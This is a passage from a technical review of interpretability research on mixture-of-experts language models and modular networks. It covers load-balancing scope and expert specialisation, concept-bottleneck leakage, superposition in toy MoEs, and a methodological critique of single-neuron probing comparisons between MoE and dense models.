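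A larger batch contains more tokens and more varied ones, and either could explain the improvement. To separate the two, Qiu and colleagues calculated the loss on tokens sampled at random from the global batch, using no more tokens than a micro-batch contains. This worked almost as well as using the full global batch, with a perplexity of 7.21 against 7.20, while ordinary micro-batches gave 7.38, so variety explains most of the gain. Only reducing the weight of the micro-batch loss helped very little.

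The experts also became more specialised by domain. Under micro-batch balancing, the router used most experts about equally often on English literature, and it chose no expert for more than 15% of the tokens in code or mathematics. Under global balancing, it chose many experts for more than 20% of the tokens in mathematics. Three kinds of Chinese text shared many of their most-used experts, and these hardly overlapped with the most-used experts for code. General English text had fewer heavily used experts.

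This is good evidence that micro-batch balancing had been suppressing specialisation by domain. It is weaker evidence about whether the experts are readable, because Qiu and colleagues mostly measured how often each expert ran, and acknowledge that they did not validate the specialisation more rigorously. The change also slowed training of the largest model by 5.8%, mostly because the load on individual processors became uneven, though adding back a very weak micro-batch loss reduced the slowdown to 2.6%. A model switched to global balancing partway through training never caught up with one that had used it from the start, probably because routing choices settle early.

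An earlier paper, *ST-MoE* (2022), reported that a global balancing loss usually made both the balance and the model worse. One possible reason is that many MoE models of that period limited how many tokens an expert could process, and tokens over the limit skipped the layer, so uneven loads could lose information. Qiu and colleagues used a method that never drops tokens, so uneven loads only slowed computation.

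### What the experts responded to

Until 2024, most evidence about experts in language models came from looking at which tokens the router sent to them. Shazeer and colleagues gave examples from an English-to-French translation model with 2,048 experts in one layer. One expert received words about research and innovation, and another received words about speed, such as "rapidly" and "swiftly". A third received the word "a" in phrases about importance or leadership, such as "plays a central". These examples cover only three experts, and each list contains the inputs with the highest router weights in one training batch, so the lists don't show what else the experts handled.

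*ST-MoE* analyses more experts. Its model has an encoder, which reads text with some passages blanked out, and a decoder, which fills in the blanks. The researchers inspected the routing by hand and found encoder experts for punctuation, verbs, proper names, numbers, and conjunctions and articles. In every encoder layer, at least one expert specialised in the placeholder tokens that mark the blanks. The researchers noted that they had picked these examples from among many experts with no clear speciality.

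The decoder's experts barely specialised. In the encoder, the router concentrated placeholder tokens as much as if it had spread them evenly over three to nine experts, depending on the layer. In the decoder, the equivalent number was about 30 out of 32. In a multilingual version of the model, one expert handled both "for" and its French equivalent "pour", but no expert specialised in a language. The researchers were not surprised by this, because they balanced the load within groups of two to four passages, which contained a few languages at most.

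*OpenMoE* (2024) found an even simpler pattern, which it calls context-independent specialisation. The router sent a given token to the same few experts almost regardless of the surrounding text. Experts specialised little by broad domain or programming language, and somewhat more by natural language. If an expert specialises in a particular token, knowing that it ran tells a person little more than they could learn by reading the text.

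In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) examined whether experts specialised by subject in Mixtral, an open model with eight experts per layer, two of which run on each token. They compared routing in three of its 32 layers across parts of the Pile, a large collection of text. To their surprise, the router used the experts in very similar proportions for physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. The proportions differed slightly only for a set of artificially generated mathematics problems.

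They did see signs of specialisation by syntax. The word "self" in Python code often went to the same expert, and so did indentation. In a middle layer, consecutive tokens also shared their first-choice expert 24% to 28% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. In late 2024, *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* noted that nobody had yet studied this kind of specialisation systematically across models.

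Qiu and colleagues report that OLMoE's experts specialise by domain more than Mixtral's do. They attribute the lack of domain specialisation in Mixtral and similar models to micro-batch balancing, which is plausible, but they tested this only on models they had trained themselves. *ReMoE* (2024) compared two small models with eight experts per layer. In the model with standard top-k routing, most experts received a roughly equal share of tokens from every domain. The other model used a ReLU instead, which let the number of active experts vary, and one of its experts received over half the tokens from scientific papers, code and a programming forum. *RouterInterp* (2026) repeated the Mixtral comparison on a newer model and found that some experts favour particular domains, though how best to describe what experts do is still disputed.

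Evidence up to 2024 suggests that experts commonly specialised by token or syntax. Specialisation by domain was weaker and depended heavily on how a model was trained. Specialisation may not be necessary for good performance. *ST-MoE* mentions models that assign tokens to experts by a fixed random rule and perform about as well as models with learned routers.

### Smaller experts and shared experts

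The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to encourage specialisation through the design of the experts. One of the two ideas in its 2024 paper *DeepSeekMoE* was to use fine-grained experts, which are smaller and more numerous, and to run more of them on each token. Splitting each of 16 experts into four and running eight of the 64 pieces, instead of two of the 16 originals, keeps the computation the same but raises the number of possible combinations from 120 to about 4.4 billion. In principle, each small expert can then specialise more narrowly.

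Shared experts run on every token. They are meant to learn what is useful for all text, such as basic grammar, so that the other experts don't each have to learn it. Qiu and colleagues used both features in their models, the larger of which have 160 experts per layer, with four chosen by the router and four shared. Shared experts might make the other experts more specialised, but the shared experts themselves are harder to study because they run on every token, so the router's choices contain no information about what they do.

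### Why developers adopted MoE models

MoE designs have become common among the largest open models. In January 2025, Qiu and colleagues cited a version of Mixtral with 141 billion parameters, MiniMax-01 with 456 billion and DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. The 2026 models A.X K2 and Kimi K3 also use MoE. It is harder to tell how common the design is among closed models, because their developers often don't publish the architecture.

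The developers mostly gave computational efficiency as their reason for using mixtures of experts. Fedus and colleagues wanted as many parameters as possible for a fixed amount of computation per token. Jiang and colleagues emphasised that Mixtral matched or beat Llama 2 70B, a dense model from Meta, on most benchmarks while using 13 billion parameters per token instead of 70 billion.

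## When the right division of a task is known, do separate modules learn it?

Nobody knows how the work inside a language model ought to be divided, so researchers who study what its experts respond to have no correct division to compare their findings with. Some researchers instead build tasks from known parts, give a network a module for each part, and measure how closely the division it learns matches the real one.

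### Routers scored against the right answer

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, trained about 20,000 small networks on tasks with 2 to 32 rules. In the simplest version, each example has two random numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label that gives the rule. Every rule has the form

y = αx₁ + βx₂

with its own α and β. If rule 1 is 2x₁ − x₂ and rule 2 is x₁ + 3x₂, the right answer for (1, 1) is 1 under the first rule and 4 under the second. They compared four systems of about the same size:

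- Monolithic: a single network receives the numbers and the label.
- Modular: there is one module per rule. Each module sees the numbers and the label, and outputs an answer and a confidence, which sets its share of the final output.
- Label-routed: the same, except that the shares depend only on the label.
- Correctly routed: the label itself selects the module, so each module handles exactly one rule.

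The correctly routed system won most comparisons, and its advantage was largest when there were many rules. The ordinary modular system usually beat the monolithic one, but often only slightly, and with few rules the monolithic network sometimes did better. Correct routing is one possible setting of the ordinary modular system's weights, but training didn't produce it.

One problem was collapse, where some modules hardly run. One measure of it is 1 − R × (the share of the least-used module), where R is the number of modules. Suppose four rules are equally common, modules 1 and 2 handle one rule each, module 4 handles two, and module 3 never runs. Collapse is then 1 − 4 × 0 = 1, the worst possible score. The other problem was poor specialisation, which Mittal and colleagues measured partly by how much information the rule gives about which module runs. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 means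 the rule gives no information. The example scores 0.25, because the rule always determines the module but one module handles two rules.

A router that picks modules at random would avoid collapse but have the worst possible specialisation. So if a network uses its modules evenly, that doesn't show that they specialise. This matters for MoE models because load balancing directly rewards even use. In the trained networks, collapse and poor specialisation both got worse as the number of rules grew. Routing by label alone helped only a little, although the label is all a router needs for this task.

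These networks had no load balancing, ran every module on every example, and used generic training settings. A well-tuned MoE might do better, and Mittal and colleagues suggested load balancing as one remedy.

Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, applied the same idea to real text. They used equal amounts of Wikipedia text in German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic, chosen because their scripts differ. The model has one layer of 32 experts, with four active per token, so each language could have four experts to itself. A reference router enforces this division.

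Enforcing the division by language on every token gave worse results than letting the router learn freely. Digits, punctuation and many names occur in all eight languages, so the division doesn't fit them. Falke and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to guess the language from a single token, without its context, and used its confidence to separate language-specific tokens from generic ones. The reference router worked best when it controlled about half of the tokens and the others were routed freely. With that split, it beat every learned router they tested.

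Falke and colleagues measured specialisation by routing purity, the share of an expert's language-specific tokens that come from its most common language, averaged over experts. An expert whose language-specific tokens are 80% Thai scores 0.8, and one that serves all eight languages equally scores 0.125. They tested 98 combinations of balancing method, strength and scope, where scope is the number of text sequences over which training evens out the load. With a scope of one sequence, experts could hardly be both pure and evenly used. With up to 64 sequences the conflict shrank, and the choice of balancing method made little difference. This supports Qiu and colleagues' explanation for weak specialisation in earlier models. Falke and colleagues also found that dropping tokens above an expert's limit cancelled the benefit of a wide scope, which supports token dropping as the reason *ST-MoE*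 found global balancing harmful.

They then trained models with 9.6 billion parameters on ordinary web data. A wider scope again gave better predictions, especially on mathematics and scientific papers, while the experts' loads stayed equally even. More specialised experts are a plausible reason, but they could not measure purity on this data because that requires known domains. The link between specialisation and performance was also much weaker when they trained the small models on web data. The rank correlation between validation loss and a combined score for specialisation and even use was −0.28, compared with −0.80 on the eight languages.

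Purity measures which tokens an expert receives, not what it does with them. In an eight-layer version, purity was low in the first MoE layer and very high in the last, so labelling experts by language may work much better in some layers than in others.

### How separate do the parts have to be?

An MoE router can keep two experts separate by running them on different tokens. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) instead studied two modules that both always run, and varied only the number of connections between them. Sun and Guyon's survey mentions this experiment, whose details show that the requirement for specialization is demanding.

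Each of two sub-networks with 100 neurons receives one handwritten digit. The correct answer is the first digit if both are odd or both are even, and the second digit otherwise. For example, the answer is 1 for 1 and 3, and 3 for 0 and 3. Each sub-network could specialise in its own digit and send the other only a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

If p is the fraction of possible cross-connections that exist, the separation score Q is

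Q = ½ × (1 − p) / (1 + p)

Q can't exceed 0.5 with two equal groups. Béna and Goodman measured specialisation by taking how strongly each sub-network relates to its own digit, subtracting how strongly it relates to the other digit, and dividing by the sum of the two. If a small readout trained on one sub-network identifies its own digit 90% of the time and the other digit 30% of the time, the score is 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. They used two other measures, one based on which weights matter for each digit and one based on correlations in activity.

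Specialisation on the readout and correlation measures began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, meaning that fewer than 1% of the possible cross-connections existed. The weight-based measure rose earlier, but not substantially until Q was about 0.4. A network with Q = 0.35, where about 18% of the cross-connections exist, would look strongly modular from its wiring alone, but it could have little or no specialisation on any of the three measures.

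In a follow-up with different network sizes, tasks and wiring, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), they looked for the conditions that produce specialisation. Three mattered:

- The subtasks have to be separable. When the two digits were strongly correlated, so that one gave away the other, the modules didn't specialise. When the inputs were letters from two different sets, they specialised more.
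- Separate inputs help. If both modules saw both digits, specialisation was much lower.
- Resources have to be tight. With separate inputs, the number of cross-connections mattered most. With shared inputs, it was the size of the modules, which specialised when one module became too small to recognise both digits.

Experts in an MoE layer resemble the shared-input case because any of them can receive the same residual stream. The result therefore gives some support to DeepSeek's use of smaller experts, but only by analogy, since the networks in the study had two modules and no router.

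Specialisation also changed while a network was processing an input, falling immediately after densely connected modules exchanged information. In networks where each module had its own output and the more confident output was used, one module often made nearly all the decisions while the other supplied context. Béna and Goodman point out that this is arguably a division of labour too, but it scores low on their measures of specialisation because the deciding module needs information about both digits. A low score can therefore mean that the modules divided the task differently from how the experimenter expected.

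### Modules in ordinary networks

A network without built-in modules might still develop them. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) looked at whether trained networks use different weights for different functions and the same weights for the same function. They froze a trained network's weights, then learned a mask that removed all but those needed for one function.

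Researchers first trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result. The two operations shared few weights in the hidden layers and more in the input and output layers, so the networks had specialised to some degree. The researchers then trained networks to do two additions, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs. These networks learned addition twice, whereas a sensible programmer would write one addition routine and call it twice.

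| Weights kept | Feed-forward network: a + b, c + d | Recurrent network: a + b, c + d |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Those needed for a + b | 100%, 1% | 100%, 1% |
| All except those needed for a + b | 20%, 94% | 2%, 100% |

With 100 possible answers, chance accuracy is 1%. The network still does the second addition almost as well after the weights for the first are removed, so the two parts do well on the test of independence. But this is a problem for anyone trying to find out where the network adds, because they could find one addition module, describe it correctly, and remove it while another remains.

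Csordás and colleagues think reuse is rare because a standard network uses the same weights to transform information and to control where it goes. To reuse a module, the network would have to convert data from different places into the same format, which they found hard for networks to learn. They saw the same lack of reuse in networks that translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions. A mask trained on some combinations of commands removed weights needed for other combinations, even though the same rules governed both.

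Béna and Goodman note that a mask can find a high-performing sub-network in random, untrained weights, so a successful mask doesn't by itself prove that training created a module. In their experiments, though, masks did substantially better on trained networks than on random ones. The removal test in the table is also less open to this objection, because it shows what the rest of the network can do.

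Changing the training can sometimes make ordinary networks modular. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained a fully connected network to produce four outputs from four inputs, with each output a different function of one input. The ideal network has four separate channels. A normally trained network mixes the inputs in its early layers and unmixes them later, so its outputs are right but it has no part that a person could assign to one input.

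They added random noise to the neurons' activations during training. Noise of constant size had no modularising effect. When the noise grew with a neuron's activation, as it does in biological neurons, the weights separated into four groups, one for each input. For a network with one hidden layer, the extra error that the noise causes is

extra error = σ² Σ w² |h|^α

where σ is the strength of the noise, h is a neuron's activation and w is one of its outgoing weights. The exponent α is 0 for constant noise and 1 or 2 for noise that depends on activity. A neuron with outgoing weights of 1 and 3 adds (1 + 9)σ² = 10σ² under constant noise, whether or not it is active. With α = 1, it adds 20σ² when its activation is 2 and nothing when it is silent. Activity-dependent noise therefore favours neurons that stay quiet unless their own input needs them. Constant noise amounts to ordinary weight decay,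 and because mixing signals doesn't raise that penalty, it gives the network no reason to separate them.

Qian and colleagues turned the formula into a penalty that has a similar effect without any noise. The approach has limits. Stronger noise made the networks more modular but less accurate, and a linear network didn't become modular at all. The amount of training data needed grew exponentially with the number of independent parts in the task. Four functions that never interact are about the easiest case for modularity. Language has far more parts, and they constantly depend on one another, so the penalty may not help much there.

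### Parts with names

In the experiments so far, people had to discover what each module did. A neural module network starts with names. It turns a question into a small program and assembles a network from matching modules. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program is

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

"Find" should mark every dog in the image, "filter" should keep the black ones, and "count" should count both groups. The sentence is true if the two counts match. A person could follow this model step by step if each module did the job in its name, but training usually checks only the final answer, so nothing forces the modules to do those jobs.

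*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether separate modules learn the intended division of a task. All the module networks received correct programs. People marked what every module should output for 536 examples from NLVR2, a dataset of sentences that are each true or false of a pair of images. The researchers compared the modules' outputs with these marks and gave each model a faithfulness score from 0 to 1 (an F1 score, which penalises both missed objects and wrong ones). The highest possible score was 0.89 because the image software had not proposed suitable boxes for every object.

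| Model | Accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, a network without named modules | 71.7% | not applicable |
| Modules, with a flexible "count" that sees the image | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| "Count" only adds up the probabilities it receives | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| "Count" also corrects for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with isolated words and pretrained modules | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The flexible version was almost as accurate as LXMERT, but its modules hardly performed the operations they were named for. In one case, "find" gave meaningless probabilities for most of the objects, yet "count" still returned the right number, three. Because "count" had access to the image, it could do the finding and filtering itself.

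Two of the repairs limit the information a module receives, much as Stevens, Myers and Constantine advised programmers to pass a module only the data it needs. The better versions of "count" receive probabilities and box positions but no visual features. The other repair isolates a module's words by blanking out the rest of the sentence. Without it, the transformer's vector for "llamas" in a sentence about eating llamas also contained information about eating, so "find[llamas]" missed llamas that weren't eating. The researchers also trained "find" and "filter" beforehand on labelled images, which adds the missing check that each module does its job.

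These repairs raised faithfulness from 0.11 to 0.47 and lowered accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points, but 0.47 is still far below 0.89. Scores were lowest on rare objects. The "find" module scored 0.71 on dogs and 0.05 on safety pins, so a person who checked a module only on common cases would have trusted it too much.

Subramanian and colleagues found a similar pattern on DROP, a set of questions about passages of text. Adding a module that could answer without intermediate steps raised performance from 60.8 to 63.5 but made the other modules less faithful. Removing a module that picks the largest number had a similar effect, because the "find" module then had to locate the longest touchdown instead of all touchdowns. Training the modules directly on intermediate outputs improved faithfulness without lowering performance. It also raised the score on unfamiliar kinds of comparison from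 32.3 to 78.3, although the more faithful image models did not generalise better.

### Concept bottlenecks and what leaks through them

In a concept bottleneck model, the first part of the network predicts a list of named human concepts, such as "has fur" or "has wings", and the second part predicts the answer from that list alone. A person can read the list and correct a mistaken concept to see how the answer changes.

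The weakness is that a concept's value is usually a number between 0 and 1, which can encode more than whether the concept is present. Suppose a model has to tell cats from dogs and its only concept is "has fur". All the animals have fur, so with equal numbers of cats and dogs, knowing that an animal has fur allows at best 50% accuracy. But during training, the first part of the model learns to output 0.97 for cats and 0.91 for dogs, and the second part learns to answer "cat" when the value is above 0.94. The model now classifies every animal correctly. Its fur predictions are also correct, since both values round to "yes", but the information it uses to tell cats from dogs is hidden in the second decimal place.

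This is concept leakage, and it spoils corrections as well as explanations. If a person sees that the model gave a dog 0.91 for "has fur" and corrects the value to 1, the model changes its answer to "cat". *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes such losses of accuracy after corrections, and measures leakage as the model's accuracy minus the best possible accuracy from the true concepts. In this example, the difference is 50 percentage points. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes leakage about the answer from leakage between concepts, as when the value for "has fur" reveals whether the animal has whiskers.

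Leakage on this scale occurs in practice. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested a standard concept bottleneck on datasets designed so that the concept labels contain no information about the answer. The model still reached high accuracy. Rounding its concept values to 0 or 1 reduced accuracy to about 50%, the level expected when the concepts are uninformative.

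Rounding is the simplest repair, but researchers disagree about whether it is enough. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* holds that models with rounded concepts by definition can't leak if the concepts are also trained separately from the final task. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) concluded that leakage may remain a problem whatever form the concepts take. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as what the unrounded values reveal about the answer beyond the rounded ones, which rounding removes by definition. But if the final task also influences how the first part learns its concepts, that part could in principle learn to output "no fur" for some dogs because this helps the second part. Rounding wouldn't prevent this, so separate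 training is probably as important as rounding.

Other repairs try to keep more accuracy. Gao and colleagues point out that a strict bottleneck can discard information that the task needs but the list of concepts doesn't cover. Some models therefore add a side channel for the remaining information and train it to contain nothing about the concepts, but then the list no longer explains the whole answer. Concept embedding models represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that this can increase leakage because a vector has room for more information. A more principled approach trains each part of the representation to keep all the information about its concept and nothing else.

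*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a test of this kind on a new image model. In the test, accuracy should fall to chance if a model uses the meaning of its concepts. The new model, which also accounts for dependencies between concepts, showed no sign of leakage, while an older design whose final part reads continuous concept values leaked strongly.

Developers have brought concept bottlenecks to language models. *Concept Layers* (2025) inserts layers of concepts into an existing model and reports that the model keeps its performance. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) lets the model learn its own concept dimensions at selected layers, so nobody has to list the concepts beforehand, but someone has to work out afterwards what each dimension represents. The largest attempt is probably Steerling, a language model with over 100,000 concepts, described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable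 Language Models* (2026). Its developers hope to reach millions.

A long list of concepts should lose less of what a language model needs, but it is also much less of a bottleneck. If the concepts have continuous values, 100,000 of them could carry more information than a residual stream with a few thousand dimensions, and nobody could check them all by hand. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a check that takes less human effort per concept. It trains one simple classifier on the true concept labels and another on the model's predicted concepts. If the second does better, the predictions contain information that the true labels don't. The check is difficult to apply to language models because it requires true labels for so many concepts.

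### What small tasks can settle

Béna and Goodman's sub-networks had few connections between them and still did not specialise. Their network was small, but it is enough to refute the general claim that separation guarantees specialisation. The module called "find" often did something else despite its clear name and assigned place in the program, so a legible design doesn't guarantee that the description is true. Both failures happened even though the designers knew the right division in advance. The experts in a language model are trained without a known division, and there is no good reason to assume that they would do better by default.

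The 1% threshold may not hold for large models. It comes from pairs of tiny recurrent networks, and a model with hundreds of experts, a router and thousands of different subtasks might specialise much more easily. Béna and Goodman raise the possibility that their setup was too simple for specialisation to appear. Of these experiments, only the routing testbed has a direct check at a larger scale, and that check concerns how balancing scope affects performance. Tests on large models are needed to find out whether their experts have jobs that a person can describe.

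## Are neurons inside experts easier to interpret than neurons in dense layers?

Elhage and colleagues expected MoE models to need less superposition because they have more neurons for the same amount of computation. Each OLMoE layer uses 8,192 neurons per token, as many as a layer of OLMo-1B, a dense model from the same family, but selects them from 65,536. The extra neurons could allow more concepts to have a neuron of their own, but training may not produce that result.

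### Superposition in small mixtures

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) extends the 2022 toy models to mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. Its network receives 20 numbers, one per feature, compresses them into a few dimensions and is trained to reproduce them. Each feature is absent 90% of the time, and each is 30% less important than the one before it. The dense version has six dimensions. The MoE version has three experts with two dimensions each, and its router sends each input to one expert.

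The dense network and each expert compute

h = Wx, then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where x is the input, h the compressed version and x′ the reconstruction. The reconstruction therefore depends on the matrix WᵀW. Its entry in row i and column j is the dot product of the directions for features i and j, which is how much feature j disturbs the reading of feature i. In the dense model, any feature can disturb any other. In the MoE, two features in different experts can't disturb each other, because the two experts never run on the same input. If the features are listed expert by expert, the non-zero entries form blocks along the diagonal. This is Simon's matrix of rooms and cubicles, except that the entries outside the blocks are exactly zero.

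The dense model represented ten features, which form 45 pairs that could all interfere. The MoE represented eight. If these were split three, three and two among the experts, only seven pairs would share an expert and could interfere. There was still some superposition inside the experts, because the MoE represented eight features in six dimensions.

Chaudhari and colleagues then used 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions in total, divided in four ways:

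| Model | Dimensions per expert | Experts active per input |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20 | not applicable |
| 4 experts | 5 | 1 |
| 10 experts | 2 | 2 |
| 20 experts | 1 | 5 |

The dense model stored the most features per dimension, and models with more experts stored fewer. The MoEs tended to level off at about one feature per dimension, the most a model can store without superposition. But they were less accurate at every level of feature sparsity, with a reconstruction loss about 0.03 to 0.08 higher than the dense model's, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that MoEs may become more interpretable without losing performance, but in this experiment that is roughly true only of the models with many experts.

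They attribute the trend to routing sparsity, but this experiment hardly varied it. The three MoEs activated a quarter, a fifth and a quarter of their experts, so the trend reflects the number of experts and their small size. Another experiment did vary routing sparsity, by activating one expert in models that had one, two or three. Superposition also generally fell as routing became sparser, but those models had only two or three features.

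The measure itself is also slightly unclear. It is

features per dimension = (1/k) × Σ pₑ‖Wᵉ‖² / m

where k is the number of active experts, m is the number of dimensions per expert, and ‖Wᵉ‖² roughly counts the features that expert e represents. The paper describes pₑ both as the probability that expert e runs and as its average router weight. The probabilities add up to k, so dividing by k gives a proper average. The router weights add up to one, and dividing by k would then make the model with five active experts look five times less crowded than it is. If the researchers used the weights, some of the fall comes from the formula.

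A bigger problem with using this study to judge whether neurons are readable is that Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean "with less superposition". They point out that a model without superposition can still have polysemantic neurons. For example, suppose an expert with two neurons stores French as (0.7, 0.7) and formulas as (0.7, −0.7). The features don't interfere, because their dot product is zero, but both neurons respond to both features. Nothing in the toy experts discourages this, because they apply no function to the separate entries of h. Real experts apply one, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with neurons.

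Not every expert had low interference either. In 100 mixtures of ten experts with ordinary random starting weights, 461 of the 1,000 experts did not represent any feature without superposition.

Routing could even encourage features to share neurons within an expert. *RouterInterp* argues that features that rarely occur together can share neurons with little interference, so training favors a router that sends unrelated subjects to the same expert. If an expert handled both chemistry and contract law, its neurons might be thoroughly polysemantic.

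### Probing twelve language models

Herbst and colleagues examined neurons directly in six MoE and six dense language models, using k-sparse probes (classifiers limited to k neurons). The probes tested for 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 20 properties of code (such as being part of a loop), 12 properties of LaTeX (a typesetting language for mathematics), and 10 properties of plain text (such as containing a digit).

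For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept. They used three quarters of the tokens to train probes on 1, 2, 4 and up to 64 neurons in each layer of the dense models and each expert of the MoEs, and tested the probes on the remaining tokens. They reported the F1 score of the best layer or expert for each concept and number of neurons.

The MoEs scored higher in all four groups of concepts, and their lead was largest when the probe could use only one neuron. A probe using one expert neuron often did almost as well as one using 64. In dense models, single-neuron probes often did badly, and some concepts were hard to detect at all. OLMoE also beat OLMo-7B, a dense model with about the same total number of parameters. The researchers took this as strong evidence that sparse routing matters more than size.

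Herbst and colleagues also found that MoEs with sparser routing tended to score higher. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts on each token, scored above comparable dense models but noticeably below Qwen3-30B-A3B, an MoE from Alibaba's Qwen team that runs a sixteenth. They suggest that the industry's move towards sparser routing is making models more monosemantic as a side effect.

### How the test could favour experts

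The probes for an expert used only the tokens that the router sent to it. Suppose 2,500 of the 5,000 tokens are verbs. An expert receives 300 of the verbs and 100 other tokens, and one of its neurons fires on 285 of the verbs and 5 of the others. On the tokens the expert received, this neuron has an F1 score of 0.97. But it fires on only 285 of the 2,500 verbs in the full set, so its F1 score there is 0.20. A neuron in a dense layer is scored on all 5,000 tokens, including difficult ones that a router might have sent to a different expert.

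Herbst and colleagues chose this filter deliberately, and it is defensible because an expert's neurons never run on the other tokens, so what they would do there has no effect on the model. Someone who knows the router's choice and the neuron's activation can tell that the token is a verb. But this signal comes from the router and the neuron together, and the comparison attributes all of it to the neuron.

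The filter can also unbalance the test. If 95% of the tokens an expert receives are verbs, a probe that always predicts "verb" has an F1 score of 0.97 without using any neuron. On the balanced tokens used for a dense model, the same probe scores 0.67. Herbst and colleagues don't describe rebalancing the tokens after filtering them. Choosing the best expert for each concept would tend to select these unbalanced cases.

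The number of candidates also affects the scores. OLMo-7B's score for a concept is the best of 32 layers, OLMoE's is the best of 1,024 experts, and Qwen3-30B-A3B's is the best of 6,144. Some of the best scores will be high by chance, and this effect is larger when there are more candidates and fewer test tokens for each. The table shows how much chance alone could raise the best score if every probe in every model had a true accuracy of 70%. The calculation assumes that the router spreads tokens evenly, that the probes' chance errors are independent, and that the researchers picked the winner by its test score.

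| Model | Share of experts active | Candidates | Test tokens per candidate | Expected best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | not applicable | 32 | 1,250 | 73% |
| Mixtral | 1/4 | 256 | 312 | 77% |
| OLMoE | 1/8 | 1,024 | 156 | 82% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1/16 | 6,144 | 78 | 88% |

Real probes make some of the same errors, so the true effect of luck is probably smaller, and accuracy isn't the same as F1. Still, luck alone would produce the same ordering as the published trend even if the neurons did not differ. Among these models, sparser routing always comes with more experts to choose from and fewer tokens for each, so the trend from Mixtral to Qwen3-30B-A3B is weak evidence about the effect of routing sparsity.

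Having more candidates would help the MoEs even if luck played no part. When k is 1, the method tests only the neuron with the largest difference in average activation in each component, so it tests one neuron in 11,008 for OLMo-7B and one in 1,024 for OLMoE. A dense layer might contain an excellent verb neuron that ranks second on this measure, and the method would never test it.

The paper's appendices don't control for the filter or the number of candidates. They add more pairs of models and, for each concept, count the experts that scored within 95% of the best one in their layer. A high count makes it less likely that the best score was a fluke, but the count is based on the same filtered tokens.

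Differences in training data also complicate the comparison within the OLMo family. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), who compared OLMoE with OLMo-7B in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, note that OLMoE trained on about 5 trillion tokens and OLMo-7B on 2.5 trillion, and that OLMoE's data gave more weight to code and mathematics. Code and LaTeX account for 32 of the 58 probing concepts. The difference in data can't easily explain OLMoE's lead on parts of speech, but it weakens the claim that routing is the cause.

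A fair comparison would need four changes:

- Test the dense neurons on the same tokens that the expert received. A second score could cover all the tokens and count those the router sends elsewhere as misses.
- Divide each dense layer into random groups the size of an expert, and choose the winner from equally many groups and experts. OLMo-7B would provide about 340 groups of 1,024 neurons.
- Pick the winner on one set of tokens and score it on another, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples in both.
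- Train the MoE and the dense model on the same data.

The random groups are probably the most informative control. If they scored as well as experts on the same tokens, the advantage would come from the filter and the search rather than from anything the experts had learned.

### Later comparisons

Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*, repeated the probing on 20 concepts related to users' preferences, such as whether a reply should be formal or casual. Probes on OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral were all more accurate than probes on dense models with similar active parameters, including when the probe used one neuron. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on positive and negative examples, so a probe that always gives the same answer scores only 50% even when the tokens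 are unbalanced. They also had about 50,000 tokens per class, which makes chance results less likely, though the tokens came from only about 100 responses per class and so were far from independent.

The replication kept the other two choices, testing each expert only on its own tokens and then picking the best one. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that picking the best of many components favours MoEs, particularly with one neuron, and that differences in training data could also contribute. They say they reduced the selection problem by selecting on test data and reporting test scores, but choosing and scoring on the same data causes that problem.

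Another of their measures gave mixed results. For each model, they trained a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns one dictionary for two models, on the versions before and after personalisation. The latents specific to the personalised version were better separated from the original model in OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B than in dense models of the same families. Mixtral showed the reverse, but its dense counterpart, Llama 2 13B, came from a different family.

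The best-matched pair of models comes from Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*. They trained a five-layer dense model and a five-layer MoE, with the same number of active parameters, on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. With a crosscoder, they found 18,940 features shared by both models, 3,226 only in the dense model and 910 only in the MoE. They concluded that the MoE's representations were more specialised.

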